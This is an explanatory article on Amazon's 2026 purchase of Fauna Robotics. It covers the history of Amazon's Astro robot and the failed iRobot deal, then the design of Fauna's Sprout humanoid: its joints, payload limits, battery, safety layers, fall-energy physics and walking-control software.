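# Amazon's acquisition of the humanoid robot maker Fauna Robotics

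## Amazon's home robots before Fauna, 2021 to 2025

Amazon bought Fauna Robotics, a New York startup with about 50 employees, in March 2026. Fauna makes Sprout, a humanoid robot a little over a metre tall. Less than two months before the acquisition, it had started selling Sprout to researchers and software developers for $50,000.

A humanoid robot has a head, a torso, two arms and usually two legs. People build houses and schools to fit their own bodies, with door handles at hand height and stairs sized for a human step, so a robot of roughly the same shape can in principle use them as they are. Fauna's humanoid, Sprout, is also a developer platform, sold with programming tools so that buyers can build their own applications. Wessling (2026), in *Amazon acquires humanoid developer Fauna Robotics*, pointed out that the robot comes with movement, control and some social behaviours built in,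 but is not a home robot for the average person's chores.

Demonstrations of home robots can easily blur the difference between teleoperation and autonomy. Teleoperation means that a person controls the robot from a distance, using a game controller, a phone or a virtual-reality headset. Autonomy is the robot's ability to carry out a task without a person steering it. A robot picking up a toy is teleoperated if someone in the next room is wearing a headset and moving its arms, and autonomous if the owner says "tidy up" and it finds the toy, works out a grip and lifts it by itself. The two can look identical on video, but only autonomy saves anyone the work. The Associated Press photograph in Fortune's *Amazon buys Fauna Robotics, maker of the Sprout humanoid robot* (2026) shows Sprout displaying its dexterity in New York in January 2026 while a person operated it remotely.

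By its own count, Amazon had put more than a million robots to work, in a business that began with its $775 million purchase of the warehouse-robot maker Kiva Systems in 2012. Little of that work carried over to the home. Charlie Tritschler, an Amazon vice president of product, said in *Meet Astro, Amazon's new robot that follows its humans around the house* (Vanian, 2021) that the consumer team had consulted the Kiva engineers early on and found a warehouse robot hard to convert. A home robot has to steer around toys on the carpet and pick out its wake word (the name that activates it) from a family conversation.

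### Astro

This work produced Astro, which Amazon announced on 28 September 2021. Vanian described it as essentially an Echo Show, Amazon's smart speaker with a touch screen, on wheels. It was not a humanoid and had no arms. It weighed about 20 pounds (9 kilograms), stood 17 inches (44 centimetres) high and had a 10-inch screen for a face, with two cartoonish circles for eyes. A camera on a periscope could rise out of the body to look at things higher up.

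Astro had to make its own map to navigate a house. Houses lack the lane markings and published maps that roads have, and people keep leaving shoes and bags in the way. Amazon (2021) described its solution as a form of simultaneous localisation and mapping, or SLAM. The software picks out fixed features of a room, such as a door frame, and uses them to estimate the robot's position. It uses the same measurements to add anything new to the map. It repeats both steps continually as the robot moves, so the map is corrected when a chair has been moved. Amazon used neural networks to choose the fixed features. Once the map existed, an owner could name a room and Astro would find its own way there, which was real autonomy at a modest task.

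Astro mostly used this mobility to bring a speaker, a screen and a camera to different parts of the house. It could follow someone around while playing podcasts or during a video call. An owner who was out could send it to the kitchen and check on a phone whether the stove was still on. It listened for unusual noises in an empty house, and it also patrolled if the owner had a paid plan from Ring, Amazon's home-security company. Amazon also promoted it for elderly people living alone, since it could find a parent to deliver a call or bring pills that someone had placed in its cargo bin. It could also carry a drink across the room in its cup holder, but one person had to load the drink and another had to take it out.

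At launch, Astro could not climb or descend stairs. Without an internet connection, it could do little more than move around and obey a few voice commands such as "stop". A charge lasted about two hours of patrolling and video, and recharging took around 45 minutes. At the demonstration Vanian watched, the robot was sometimes slow to respond to its name, and it missed its charging dock on the first attempt and had to back up and try again. Amazon nevertheless said the same day that it believed every home would have at least one robot within five to ten years (2026 to 2031).

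Published accounts give different prices for Astro because Amazon changed the price. Axios' *Amazon's new robot puts Alexa on wheels* (2021) reported a launch price of $999 by invitation, including six months of a Ring security plan, and an eventual price of $1,449. A year later, Gurman and Day's *Amazon says a wide release of its Astro home robot is finally 'in sight'* (2022) gave the same prices, rounded to $1,000 and $1,450. By September 2023, GeekWire had found the robot on Amazon's website at $1,599. Amazon raised the planned regular price sometime between September 2022 and September 2023, and it is unclear whether anyone ever paid $1,449.

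Amazon sold Astro through Day 1 Editions, a programme for its more experimental products, in which customers request an invitation and wait. Dave Limp, who then ran Amazon's devices division, told Gurman and Day that the company had hoped to ship the first units before the end of 2021, but parts shortages had delayed them until late January or February 2022. The design added to the delay because Amazon's engineers had packed in sensors and four processors, partly to keep the robot from falling down stairs, and any of these extra parts could run short. "In many ways, we overbuilt the hardware there," Limp said. He also admitted that the robot could still have trouble in unusual rooms, such as those with floor-to-ceiling glass near a mirror. He thought general release was less than a year away.

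GeekWire counted at least 25 mentions of Astro at Amazon's autumn product event in 2022. There were none at the 2023 event, and by then Ken Washington, the vice president in charge of consumer robotics, had left for a medical-device company. In response to questions, Amazon said that this would be "a long journey" and that Astro's future was bright.

The number of homes the robot reached is unknown. Tritschler said at the launch that Amazon had built "well over 1,000". In February 2022 Mark Gurman of Bloomberg News reported that the company had shipped a few hundred at most. By Limp's account, shipping had only just begun, so the estimate is almost no help in judging later sales, though people have since repeated it as a judgment of the product. In September 2022 Gurman and Day still called the robots a rare sight outside Amazon. Limp said that hundreds of thousands of people had requested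 an invitation, but that he did not know how many would buy. Requests were free, so that figure measures curiosity. No public evidence supports or rules out a total above a few thousand.

Reviewers mostly liked the robot but could not say what it was for. Lauren Goode of *Wired* called it "a robot without a cause". Limp responded in 2022 that his teams were working to put more personality into the robot's answers, which did not really address the complaint.

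### The business version, and what Amazon withdrew in 2024

Limp also said that the strength of demand from businesses had surprised him, and this led Amazon to adapt Astro as a security robot for them. Ring announced a pilot in September 2022, and Amazon launched Astro for Business in November 2023. In Amazon's *Introducing Astro for Business* (2023), Anthony Robson, the head of product for Astro, argued that fixed cameras leave blind spots that a moving camera can check. This is a stronger argument than Amazon had for the household version, because a camera on wheels has an obvious use in an empty warehouse at night, where there are probably no stairs to block it.

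The robot started at $2,350 and could patrol up to 5,000 square feet (about 465 square metres). GeekWire reported in July 2024 that subscriptions cost an extra $60 a month for programmed routes and alerts, $20 for video storage, and $99 for remote monitoring by human guards. A business that took all three paid $179 a month, or $2,148 a year. According to Ring's *Information About Astro Secure*, the robot ran scheduled patrols and drove to triggered alarm sensors on its own, but on the most expensive plan a guard could take over remotely and steer it for a closer look at a stranger.

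Amazon ended the programme on 3 July 2024, less than eight months after the launch. The business robots needed Amazon's support to function, and they stopped working on 25 September. Amazon refunded the full price of the device, gave customers a $300 credit towards a replacement, and encouraged them to send the robots for recycling. It offered no way to convert one into a household Astro.

The reasons the business version failed are partly guesswork. Lindo St. Angel, the Amazon vice president who had taken over consumer robotics, told employees in an email that the company wanted to focus entirely on home robots. heise online's *Humanoid robot Sprout for research* attributed the failure to the paid subscriptions, and GeekWire noted early complaints that they were complicated. Amazon declined to say how many customers the business version had, so outsiders cannot tell whether the subscriptions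 drove buyers away or whether few businesses wanted a patrol robot at any price.

Amazon discontinued the business version of Astro in July 2024 but kept the household version, which stayed on sale by invitation at $1,600. Ring told customers that the household robot "isn't impacted and is still supported", although its owners lost the Astro Secure subscription, which some of them used for security patrols at home. Short histories of the product tend to confuse the two versions. The account at heise online, for example, moves from the home robot to the business robot and concludes that "the robot was discontinued in July 2024", which a reader can easily take to mean both. A year later Amazon was still hiring for Astro. Listings on its *Consumer Robotics* page included staff to collect data for the robotics group in June 2025 and a marketing manager for Astro that July. These listings are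 evidence that the project was still active nearly four years after its announcement, but hardly that it was successful.

### The iRobot deal

While Astro was still awaiting a wide release, Amazon tried to buy iRobot, which had sold more than 30 million home robots by 2020. Three members of the Artificial Intelligence Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had founded the company in 1990, and it released the Roomba, a disc-shaped robot vacuum cleaner, in 2002. On 5 August 2022 Amazon agreed to buy iRobot for about $1.7 billion (Gurman and Day gave the figure as $1.65 billion).

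American and European regulators both scrutinized the agreement, for somewhat different reasons. In September 2022 the US Federal Trade Commission asked the companies for more information. It was concerned about Amazon's market power and about Roombas' maps of customers' homes. Since 2018 some Roombas had been able to map several floors and store the maps in the cloud. The sale would have given those maps to Amazon, which settled federal privacy complaints over Alexa and Ring in 2023.

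The European Commission opened a formal investigation in July 2023, focusing on Amazon's marketplace, where iRobot's competitors sell their own vacuum cleaners. In preliminary objections that November, it argued that owning the Roomba would give Amazon both the ability and the incentive to disadvantage those competitors. It said Amazon could remove their vacuums from sale, push them down the search results or make their advertising more expensive. Amazon would lose some commission on their sales, but the Commission thought that extra Roomba sales could more than make up for it, particularly in countries such as France and Germany, where many buyers found their vacuum cleaner on Amazon.

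Amazon replied that iRobot already faced intense competition, and that new money would let it develop products faster and cut prices. The British competition authority found no problem for its own market and cleared the purchase in June 2023. The dispute depended on whether rival makers could reach enough customers by other routes if Amazon disadvantaged them in its shop, a factual question that was never settled. In January 2024 the two companies called off the deal before the Commission had issued a decision, saying they saw no path to approval in the European Union. David Zapolsky, Amazon's general counsel, argued that such acquisitions help companies like iRobot compete against firms from countries with looser rules.

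By then iRobot was in financial trouble. It had borrowed $200 million in 2023 to fund its operations, which led Amazon to lower its offer to $1.42 billion, and it lost $305 million that year on revenue of $891 million. When the purchase fell through, Amazon paid iRobot a $94 million termination fee. iRobot laid off 31 percent of its staff, and its chief executive and co-founder, Colin Angle, left. On 14 December 2025 the company filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a business restructure its debts under court supervision. Its new owner is Shenzhen Picea Robotics, the Chinese manufacturer that had been building its vacuum cleaners.

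iRobot's bankruptcy supports one half of Amazon's argument, that iRobot was a weakening company under pressure from competitors, and the eventual buyer was the kind of firm that Zapolsky had in mind. But it doesn't prove the regulators wrong, because the Commission was worried about what Amazon might do to other vacuum makers, and a shop owner can squeeze its suppliers whether its own brand is weak or strong. Waiting a year and a half for approval probably also harmed iRobot, though it is hard to separate that harm from the losses the company was already making.

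The failed purchase meant that Amazon still had no mass-market home robot. It may also have made a small company seem easier to acquire than an established one. A competition authority would have far less reason to object to the purchase of a startup with a research robot and no household customers than to the purchase of the Roomba's maker. Amazon has not given this as a reason for choosing Fauna.

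### Jibo and Anki

Other companies had also struggled with home robots. Two American companies tried to sell robots mainly as companions, and both had closed before Amazon introduced Astro.

Jibo grew out of the work of Cynthia Breazeal, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It was a tabletop robot with a round screen for a face, which swivelled towards whoever was speaking, told jokes, took photographs and answered questions. Many people backed it in a 2014 crowdfunding campaign, but it did not reach buyers until 2017, at $899. By then, Amazon's Echo speakers could perform most of its practical functions and sold for about $100 or less. Too few people would pay about $800 more for Jibo's charm. The company sold its assets in 2018. The following year, its robots played owners a farewell message explaining that the servers behind most of their functions would soon be shut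 down.

Anki priced its robots well but still failed. Its Cozmo, a palm-sized toy robot with an expressive face, cost $180 when it came out in 2016 and sold well. A later model, Vector, cost $250. Each toy brought in money only once, usually around Christmas, but Anki had to pay the engineers who developed the robots' personalities all year, and it relied on investors to cover the gap. It shut down in 2019, when a late round of financing fell through. When Astro launched, Vanian grouped Anki with Pepper, a humanoid robot that the Japanese group SoftBank had recently stopped mass-producing because too few customers wanted it.

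### Demand, usefulness and price by 2025

iRobot had shown that people would buy home robots in very large numbers if the robot did one tedious job tolerably well. People were also interested in a more general machine, but Amazon only ever sold Astro by invitation, so it never tested how much of that interest would turn into sales. Commentators who call Astro a commercial flop are probably right, but they are inferring this from Amazon's reluctance to sell more.

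A few fixed cameras and speakers could do nearly everything Astro did just as well, and they didn't need a battery or have to climb stairs. Fixed devices cannot do physical work, but Astro could do little of it either, since it could carry a cup but not pick one up. Buyers valued the Roomba's one physical task, cleaning floors, more than Astro's many informational ones.

Price was only part of the problem for home robots. Astro's price rose 60 percent, from $999 to $1,599, without the robot becoming noticeably more useful, which probably hurt it. But Cozmo was cheap and popular, and its maker still closed. iRobot had a useful product at a price that millions accepted, but it went bankrupt, partly because competitors could make much the same thing for less. A home robot needed a job that people valued, and its maker needed a way to keep earning money from it after the first sale or after imitators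 arrived.

This record supports a fair argument for arms and hands, which would let a home robot attempt physical chores that Astro could not. These products left open whether a humanoid could do those chores on its own at a price a household would pay. Sprout cost about 31 times as much as Astro when it went on sale in January 2026.

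## Fauna's founding and the design of Sprout's body, 2024 to January 2026

Rob Cochran and Josh Merel founded Fauna Robotics in New York in 2024. They had worked together at CTRL-labs, which made an armband that picked up the signals travelling from the brain to the hand. The armband let people control a computer without surgery, according to Creative Destruction Lab's *Josh Duyan*, a profile of a former CTRL-labs executive. Facebook bought CTRL-labs in 2019. Cochran then spent four years at Goldman Sachs, according to The Star's *Not ready for robots in homes?* (2026), before he and Merel teamed up again. Cochran became Fauna's chief executive and Merel its chief technology officer.

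Cochran's experience was mainly in shipping products. Ilya Fushman (2026), in *Fauna Robotics + Amazon*, credited him with shipping neural interfaces, autonomous vehicles and large AI systems, and Merel with years of research on how legged machines move. Fushman had reason to be generous, since his venture-capital firm, Kleiner Perkins, had invested in Fauna and he was congratulating the founders on selling it, but the division he describes matches their careers.

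Merel had worked at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, where he trained robots in simulated environments. *Nature* published his study of a virtual rat whose movements a neural network controls. One of his co-authors, Diego Aldarondo, also joined Fauna. By 2024 Merel had published at least 41 papers, according to the bibliographic listing *Josh Merel*. They include work on humanoid motion and on estimating hand pose from electrical signals in the muscles, which is close to what CTRL-labs did.

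The founders brought in Anthony Moschella to work on the hardware. He was a former vice president at Peloton who had helped design its exercise bikes, treadmills and rowing machines. Experience with heavy, powered equipment that people keep at home and put their full weight on is unusual in robotics, and probably useful for a household robot. Moschella told The Star that many robotics companies were "not versed in the cultural context" of being around a robot. His inspirations were R2-D2 and BB-8 from *Star Wars*, neither of which looks human.

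Fauna may have had a third founder, Lerrel Pinto. ZoomInfo's *Fauna Robotics* names him alongside Cochran and Merel, and AlleyWatch (2025), a news site for New York startups, tagged him in its report on the company's funding. Pinto and an A. Iyer, presumably the Aadhithya Iyer who later worked on Sprout, co-wrote a 2024 paper on steering robots through a virtual-reality headset. But Fauna's launch announcement mentions only two co-founders, and Pinto is not among the 49 people credited in the company's technical paper, *Fauna Sprout* (Fauna Robotics Team, 2026). He may have helped start the company and left before the launch.

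Cochran and Merel thought that other companies' humanoids were unsuitable for homes. Cochran called their look "industrial automotive machismo" and objected to their weight: "If they fell on you, it'd be a real problem." Fauna's mission was to "increase play and reduce work for humankind", according to an early recruitment notice that NYU ITP (2026) carried for New York University students. In an interview for *Introducing Sprout, a new humanoid development platform* (Oitzman, 2026), Cochran explained how the founders thought the market would develop by comparing robots to personal computers, which found interesting uses only after the Apple II and the BASIC language let ordinary programmers write applications.

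Fauna worked on the robot in secret for about two years. "We wanted to ship before we talked," Cochran said in Automated's *Rob Cochran on Shipping a Developer-First Humanoid at Fauna Robotics*.

### How much money Fauna raised

Published figures for Fauna's funding range from $16.6 million to $46.6 million. The lowest comes from the company's Form D, a notice that American companies normally must file with the Securities and Exchange Commission within 15 days of first selling shares privately. The form records how much a company is offering and has sold so far. AlleyWatch reported on 24 February 2025 that Fauna's form showed $16.6 million sold to 28 investors, out of an offering of $17.1 million.

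Sacra's *Fauna Robotics*, an analysis by a firm that researches private companies, gives more detail from the same filing. Fauna had sold $16.605 million of a $17.105 million offering, with the first sale on 6 February. Sacra treats this as part of a $30 million seed round (a startup's first substantial sale of shares) that Kleiner Perkins led in 2025 and that Quiet Capital and Lux Capital joined. The other $13.4 million would then have arrived after the filing, which is plausible because companies file a Form D soon after they begin selling. But the offering had only $500,000 left to sell, so Fauna must have enlarged the round or made a further sale that Sacra counts as part of it. Startups Gallery's *Fauna Robotics* dates the $30 million to 10 July 2025, which fits a round that grew over several months, but it names Lux Capital as the leader.

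Fast AI Jobs' *Fauna Robotics jobs, careers, and hiring context* lists $46.6 million in funding. This is exactly $30 million plus the $16.6 million from February, so the total appears to include the February money twice. It would be correct only if the whole $30 million came in after February. The best estimate is $30 million in total, but it rests on second-hand accounts, and neither Fauna nor its investors have published a breakdown.

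### Frame, joints and sensors

Sprout is 107 centimetres tall, about the height of a five-year-old, 45 wide and 21 deep, and weighs 22.7 kilograms. Its frame is made of aluminium and composite materials under a soft, padded exterior. A handle on the back lets a person move it around. It can rest on a chair, whereas larger humanoids in laboratories often hang from a gantry, a frame that catches them when they fall.

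Fauna Robotics (2026) said in its launch announcement that it manufactured Sprout in the United States, with its engineering and production teams in New York City. Cochran argued in Fauna Robotics' *The Robot You're Looking For* that keeping engineering and production close together makes products better and safer, because problems found on the assembly line reach the designers quickly. The parts come from what Fauna's engineers describe as a "flexible global supply chain". They say the design, which has few parts and standard fasteners, could move from small batches to mass production, but they had not shown this by January 2026.

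Sprout has 29 degrees of freedom, or independent joint movements. Fauna Robotics' specification page lists six for each arm, five for each leg, two for the neck and one for each gripper. Adding one for each eyebrow brings the total to 28. The remaining one is probably at the waist, since Fauna's engineers describe an operator bending the robot there while it kneels. Jacob Mehnert, who compiled a specification list for the repair site iFixit, counted the eyebrows separately and listed 29 plus two. Fauna includes the eyebrows in its 29, which leaves 27 joints to move the body.

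An arm needs at least six joints to bring its gripper to any point within reach at any angle, because it takes three numbers to describe an object's position and three more to describe which way it is turned. In practice, the joints' limits rule out some combinations of position and angle. A leg with five joints cannot place and angle the foot quite as freely, but it saves a motor on each side, along with its weight and power use.

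Sprout's main sensor is a stereo camera in the head, which estimates distance by comparing the views from two lenses. Four time-of-flight sensors help the robot avoid obstacles by emitting light and timing its return. An inertial measurement unit in the torso tracks acceleration and rotation, which the robot needs for balance. Sprout also has four microphones, placed so that software can work out which direction a sound came from.

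These sensors have a blind spot near the floor. During a demonstration for the Associated Press in January 2026, Sprout turned sharply to avoid a person and hit its foot on a table wheel that was too low for its cameras to detect. It recovered its balance and kept walking. This was a single incident in an office, but homes often have pets, toys and other obstacles at that height.

Fauna gave Sprout a face with motorised eyebrows and a ring of coloured lights instead of the screens that Jibo, Cozmo and Astro used. The engineers wanted expressions that looked like part of a physical body. The top of the head has studs for toy bricks, so owners can decorate it.

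The main computer is an Nvidia Jetson AGX Orin with 64 gigabytes of memory, a compact board that many robot makers use. It handles perception and planning, and sends movement commands to smaller processors that control the motors directly. These processors run on a fixed schedule however busy the main computer is. A robot balancing on two legs has to correct itself many times a second, and a delay caused by something like a speech program could make it fall.

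### What the arms and grippers can hold

Fauna published the following limits for each arm, which it calls theoretical maximums.

| Arm position | Under 10 seconds | Under 90 seconds | Indefinitely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised forward | 3.7 kg | 1.75 kg | 0.7 kg |
| Raised to the side | 5.6 kg | 2.5 kg | 0 kg |
| Elbow bent | 11.2 kg | 5.0 kg | 1.1 kg |

The limits fall with time because motors overheat. An electric motor's torque, or turning force, is roughly proportional to the current through it, but the heat in its windings rises with the square of the current, so doubling the torque produces about four times the heat. The motor can absorb this for a few seconds, but after that it has to shed heat as fast as it makes it. It also draws current, and so heats up, while holding something still.

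The arm's position matters because torque is force multiplied by distance. Sprout's arm is 48 centimetres long, so holding 3.7 kilograms straight out in front puts a torque of about 17 newton-metres on the shoulder (3.7 × 9.81 × 0.48), not counting the arm's own weight. Bending the elbow brings the load closer to the body, so the same motors can hold more. The sideways figures are odd because the arm can briefly hold more there than in front but can't hold any load indefinitely. Fauna advises against keeping the arm out sideways for long, even with an empty gripper. Perhaps the motor that carries the arm in that direction is stronger but heats up faster. Fauna has released little about its motors, as heise online's *Fauna Robotics launches Sprout humanoid robot for research and development* noted.

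The 11.2-kilogram figure is the most likely to mislead, because it applies to the arm, and the gripper is much weaker. Fauna's software limits the force at the fingertips to 12 newtons, roughly the weight of a 1.2-kilogram object, so that the robot does not crush someone's finger. Friction stops a gripped object from slipping. If each side of the gripper presses with 12 newtons and the coefficient of friction is 0.8, a reasonable assumption for rubber on a dry surface, the grip can support 2 × 0.8 × 12, or about 19 newtons, which is the weight of an object of about 2 kilograms. An 11.2-kilogram load weighs 110 newtons, so Sprout could hold one only by hooking the gripper under a handle, if at all.

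In a home, the indefinite ratings are more useful. An arm that can hold 1.1 kilograms with the elbow bent can carry a book, a teddy bear or a litre of water in a light bottle, but not a full saucepan.

### Battery life

Sprout runs at a nominal 46.8 volts and takes a standard battery of 5,000 milliamp-hours or an extended one of 10,000. Multiplying voltage by charge gives the stored energy:

- standard: 46.8 V × 5 Ah = 234 watt-hours
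- extended: 46.8 V × 10 Ah = 468 watt-hours

Fauna gives a running time of 3 to 3.5 hours but does not say which battery it means. Dividing the battery's energy by that time gives the robot an average power use of 67 to 78 watts if Fauna means the standard battery, or 134 to 156 watts if it means the extended one.

The higher range is more believable. Nvidia rates the Jetson computer at up to 60 watts, so a total of 67 to 78 watts would leave very little for the motors, sensors and lights when the computer is busy. heise online also attributed the running time to the larger battery. If that is right, the standard battery lasts about 1.5 to 1.75 hours, slightly less than Astro's two hours of patrolling.

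It is also unclear what the robot was doing during those three hours. A humanoid that walks or crouches continuously uses more power than one sitting on a chair. Buyers can swap the battery when it runs down, so a laboratory with a spare can keep using the robot. A household robot would need to recharge itself or need its owner to change the battery.

### Three layers of safety

Fauna's engineers divided the robot's safety features into three layers, the first of which is mechanical and electrical. Sprout is small and light, so it has less energy to deliver in a collision, and its soft panels spread the contact over a longer time. The engineers also reduced the number of pinch points (gaps between moving parts that can trap a finger), hot surfaces and exposed electrical hazards. The motors are backdrivable, meaning that someone pushing on an arm can turn its motor through the gears. Stiff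 gearing would hold the arm almost rigid, making it hard for a person caught against it to push it away.

The second layer runs on embedded processors separate from the main computer. They monitor the robot in real time, take readings from the obstacle sensors and enforce limits even if a program on the main computer fails. This matters more for a developer platform than for a finished product, because Sprout's buyers will run their own untested code on it.

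The third layer is control software. Fauna trained Sprout to yield when pushed, and the robot uses its cameras to steer around people. Ana Pervan, a Fauna research scientist who works on navigation, told The Star that if someone steps in front of Sprout, "it'll plan a new path around you".

Layers of protection help only if they fail for different reasons. Sprout's separate processors protect well against a software crash, but the robot also relies on software to enforce its 12-newton grip limit and the motor torque limits that Fauna advertises. A bug could change those limits, but not the robot's weight or padding.

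A loss of power is the harder case. Sprout has an emergency stop, but Fauna's paper does not explain what the legs do when someone presses it. Cutting the power is usually safe on a wheeled robot like Astro, because the machine stops. A two-legged robot stays upright only by constantly adjusting its joints. If it loses power while standing, it falls, and neither the processors nor the control software can do much about it. Only the first layer remains, and how much it protects depends largely on the energy of the fall.

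### The energy of a fall

The energy that gravity releases when an object falls is

E = mgh

where m is its mass, g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 metres per second squared) and h is the distance that its centre of mass drops. Fauna says that Sprout has a low centre of gravity but has not published the height. Assuming 0.55 metres, about half the robot's height, the energy is 22.7 × 9.81 × 0.55, or about 120 joules. A 12-kilogram weight dropped from a metre releases about the same. The true figure is probably nearer 100 joules, because the centre of mass of a robot lying on the floor is still about 10 centimetres up.

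If Fauna enlarged Sprout to 1.70 metres, the height of an adult, and kept the same shape and materials, every length would grow by a factor of 1.59. Volume, and therefore mass, grows with the cube of length, so the robot would weigh about 91 kilograms. Its centre of mass would rise to 0.87 metres. The energy of a fall would be 91 × 9.81 × 0.87, or about 780 joules, more than six times as much as for the current Sprout. This energy grows with the fourth power of height because it is proportional to mass times the drop, and the drop grows in proportion to height.

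Fauna's paper cites a related warning from Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of iRobot. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), Brooks wrote that people who feel safe beside a half-sized humanoid should not expect to feel safe beside a full-sized one. His main concern was the energy that powerful motors pump into the legs when today's humanoids start to lose their balance. If the robot fails to recover, he argued, the legs still have that energy and can swing hard into whatever is nearby. He calculated that a robot twice as tall needs eight times as much energy (two cubed), and possibly more because its legs would have to be proportionally thicker. He advised people to stay at least 3 metres from a full-sized walking robot.

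Brooks calculated that the energy in a robot's moving limbs rises with the cube of its height, whereas the energy of a fall rises with the fourth power. The cube is correct if a larger robot's limbs move at the same speed, because their energy then rises only with their mass. But Brooks assumed the same acceleration, and a larger limb accelerates over a longer distance, which adds another factor of height. Doubling the height would then multiply the energy by 16 rather than 8, so Brooks seems to have understated the increase.

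Sprout's design addresses part of Brooks's objection. Fauna limited the motors' torque, which restricts how much energy the legs can pick up, and trained the controllers to avoid forceful corrections. Brooks described very stiff robots, and a compliant robot with backdrivable motors should be less dangerous when it stumbles. But none of this reduces the energy a robot gains from gravity when it falls.

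The enlarged Sprout is also a worst case, because engineers can make a robot taller without scaling up everything else in proportion. Neo, a home humanoid from 1X, weighs about 60 pounds (27 kilograms), according to the Modern CTO Podcast. If its centre of mass were as high as the 1.70-metre Sprout's, a fall would release about 230 joules, twice as much as a fall by the actual Sprout but less than a third of the 780 joules for the enlarged version. A light build can therefore offset much of the safety a robot loses by being taller, although the actual Sprout still has the advantage.

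How badly a falling robot would hurt someone depends on more than its energy. The average force of an impact is the energy absorbed divided by the stopping distance, so padding that doubles the distance halves the force. It also matters whether the robot lands on a foot or a head, and how much of the energy goes into the floor. Fauna's engineers reported no impact tests in their paper, and Brooks, who called small robots "safe-ish", offered no injury data for them. The physics supports Fauna's claim that Sprout is safer than a larger robot of the same design, but it does not establish that Sprout is safe around small children. Cochran keeps a video of his two-year-old twins jumping up and down as Sprout greets them. A typical two-year-old weighs about 12 kilograms, roughly half as much as the robot.

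### What Fauna gave up

Fauna's engineers were fairly open about the design's compromises, the most obvious of which is the hands. Each gripper can only open and close, whereas a hand with several jointed fingers could turn a key or shift an object in its grasp. The engineers preferred a light, robust gripper that would survive falls and crawling. They expected Sprout to fetch things and hand them over, and thought reliable whole-body movement mattered more for this than dexterity.

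Fauna also left out wrist cameras to keep the robot simpler. Sprout's view of its hands comes from its head camera, and its own arm or gripper can block that view just as the gripper closes on an object. Fauna considers the head camera sufficient for a broad range of research. It probably is, but many household chores involve reaching into a cupboard or behind something, where a head camera is least useful.

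Touch might make up for some of this, but Fauna lists no touch sensors among the robot's specifications. In his essay, Brooks mainly argues that robots will not learn human dexterity from video alone, because people rely so heavily on touch. He writes that the hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 sensitive touch receptors. Fauna avoids the problem by using simple grippers that aren't meant for dexterous work. That is reasonable for a research robot, but a household version would be unable to do many of the chores that would justify having arms.

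Fauna specifies that Sprout is for indoor use at 10 to 30 degrees Celsius. Mehnert lists a protection rating of IP20, which means no protection against water, so this version can't be used to wash dishes.

The last compromise is height, which Fauna's engineers acknowledge "imposes limitations in certain environments". A kitchen worktop is usually about 90 centimetres high, so only the top 17 centimetres of Sprout would show above it. Fauna does not give the shoulder height, but if it is 80 centimetres, Sprout's 48-centimetre arms can reach up to about 1.3 metres, just short of most wall cupboards. Brooks argued that humanoids need to be full-sized to work in spaces built for people. Sprout can use the floor, low tables and chairs of an ordinary home, but much of the kitchen is too high for it. Fauna's engineers think the gain in safety is worth this, and they are probably right for a research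 robot in a laboratory, where researchers can put things on a lower table.

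## How Sprout walks, is steered, finds its way and talks

The software Fauna shipped with Sprout in January 2026 could balance the robot, move it between postures and guide it around a building it had already mapped. It could do little with the robot's hands, so to pick something up, Sprout needed a person steering it or a program the buyer had written.

Fauna built this software from separate components, each with one job, such as walking, mapping or recognising speech. The components exchange messages through ROS 2, an open-source framework that many robot makers use. A developer can replace one component and keep the rest. Developers write their own programs in Python or C++. If a model needs more computing power than the robot's computer has, they can run it on a nearby workstation.

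Other companies use a single neural network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into movement. *Fauna Sprout* gives Google's Gemini Robotics and the startup Physical Intelligence as examples. A single network can draw on everything in the camera image, whereas separate components lose information as they pass results along. A route planner that receives only a grid of free and blocked squares, for example, cannot tell a curtain from a wall. But engineers struggle to find out why a single network failed, or to put a firm limit on one part of its behaviour. Fauna wanted such limits because Sprout moves among people. Separate components are a sensible choice for a robot whose buyers will rewrite parts of the software, although a task fails whenever any component it depends on fails.

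### Walking and changing posture

Sprout walks using a control policy, a trained neural network that sets targets for its joints. The network's inputs are a command and a short history of joint movements, inertial sensor readings and the network's own previous outputs. They do not include camera images.

The walking command has several parts:

- the speed and direction of travel
- the rate of turning
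- the forward and sideways tilt of the body
- the height of the body above the ground
- the positions of the arms and torso

Either a route-planning program or a person with a headset can send commands in this form, and the policy responds the same way to both.

Fauna trained the policies by reinforcement learning, which gives a network a numerical reward when its actions produce good results and adjusts the network to increase that reward. A real robot would break long before it had fallen often enough to learn, so Fauna used Isaac Sim, Nvidia's physics simulator, which can run many copies of a robot at once. Fauna has not published how many copies it used, but 4,000 copies running at real-time speed would produce a year of practice in a little over two hours.

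A policy that works in simulation can fail on the real robot if the simulated motors are too good. The torque a direct-current motor can produce falls as it speeds up, roughly according to

τ_max = τ_stall × (1 − ω/ω₀)

where τ_stall is the torque at standstill, ω is the motor's speed and ω₀ is its top speed with no load. At half its top speed, the motor has only half its standstill torque. A policy trained without this limit might rely on a hard kick from a leg that is already swinging fast, and the real leg could not deliver it. Fauna's engineers built the limit into their simulated motors, along with delays and power limits, and refined the models with measurements from real motors.

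On the robot, a simpler controller turns each target into a torque. Engineers call the method proportional-derivative control, and its usual form is

τ = k_p(q* − q) − k_d q̇

where q* is the target angle, q is the actual angle and q̇ is the speed of the joint. The first term acts like a spring that pulls the joint towards its target, and the second like a damper that slows it down. Fauna has not released its settings, but an example shows their effect. If k_p is 40 newton-metres per radian, a push that turns the joint by 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) meets a resistance of 4 newton-metres. If k_p is 400, the same push meets 40. Limits on current and power then cap the torque, whatever the network has asked for.

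Sprout has different policies for walking, kneeling, crawling and other postures. A state machine, a program that is in exactly one of a fixed set of states at a time, chooses which policy is in control. Each state has its own safety checks, such as limits on posture, and the robot can switch between states only in ways that Fauna has defined. The policies are separate partly because they rest on different assumptions. For example, a walking robot touches the ground only with its feet, but a crawling one also uses its arms and knees. The separation also lets Fauna's engineers retrain the crawling policy without risk of making Sprout worse at walking.

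Switching directly between two policies is risky even when each is stable on its own. If the walking policy took over while Sprout was still sitting on a chair, it would start from a pose that wasn't in its training. Fauna trained separate controllers for these transitions to imitate short sequences from human motion capture and from animators. The engineers randomly varied the starting pose during training so that the robot could still stand up if it was sitting slightly crooked. Each transition has its own safety conditions, and the software can abort it partway through.

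Fauna trained Sprout to use compliant control, which is motor control that yields to an outside push instead of resisting it. In simulation, Fauna disturbed the robot, varied the physics, and rewarded policies that kept it stable while opposing the outside force as little as possible.

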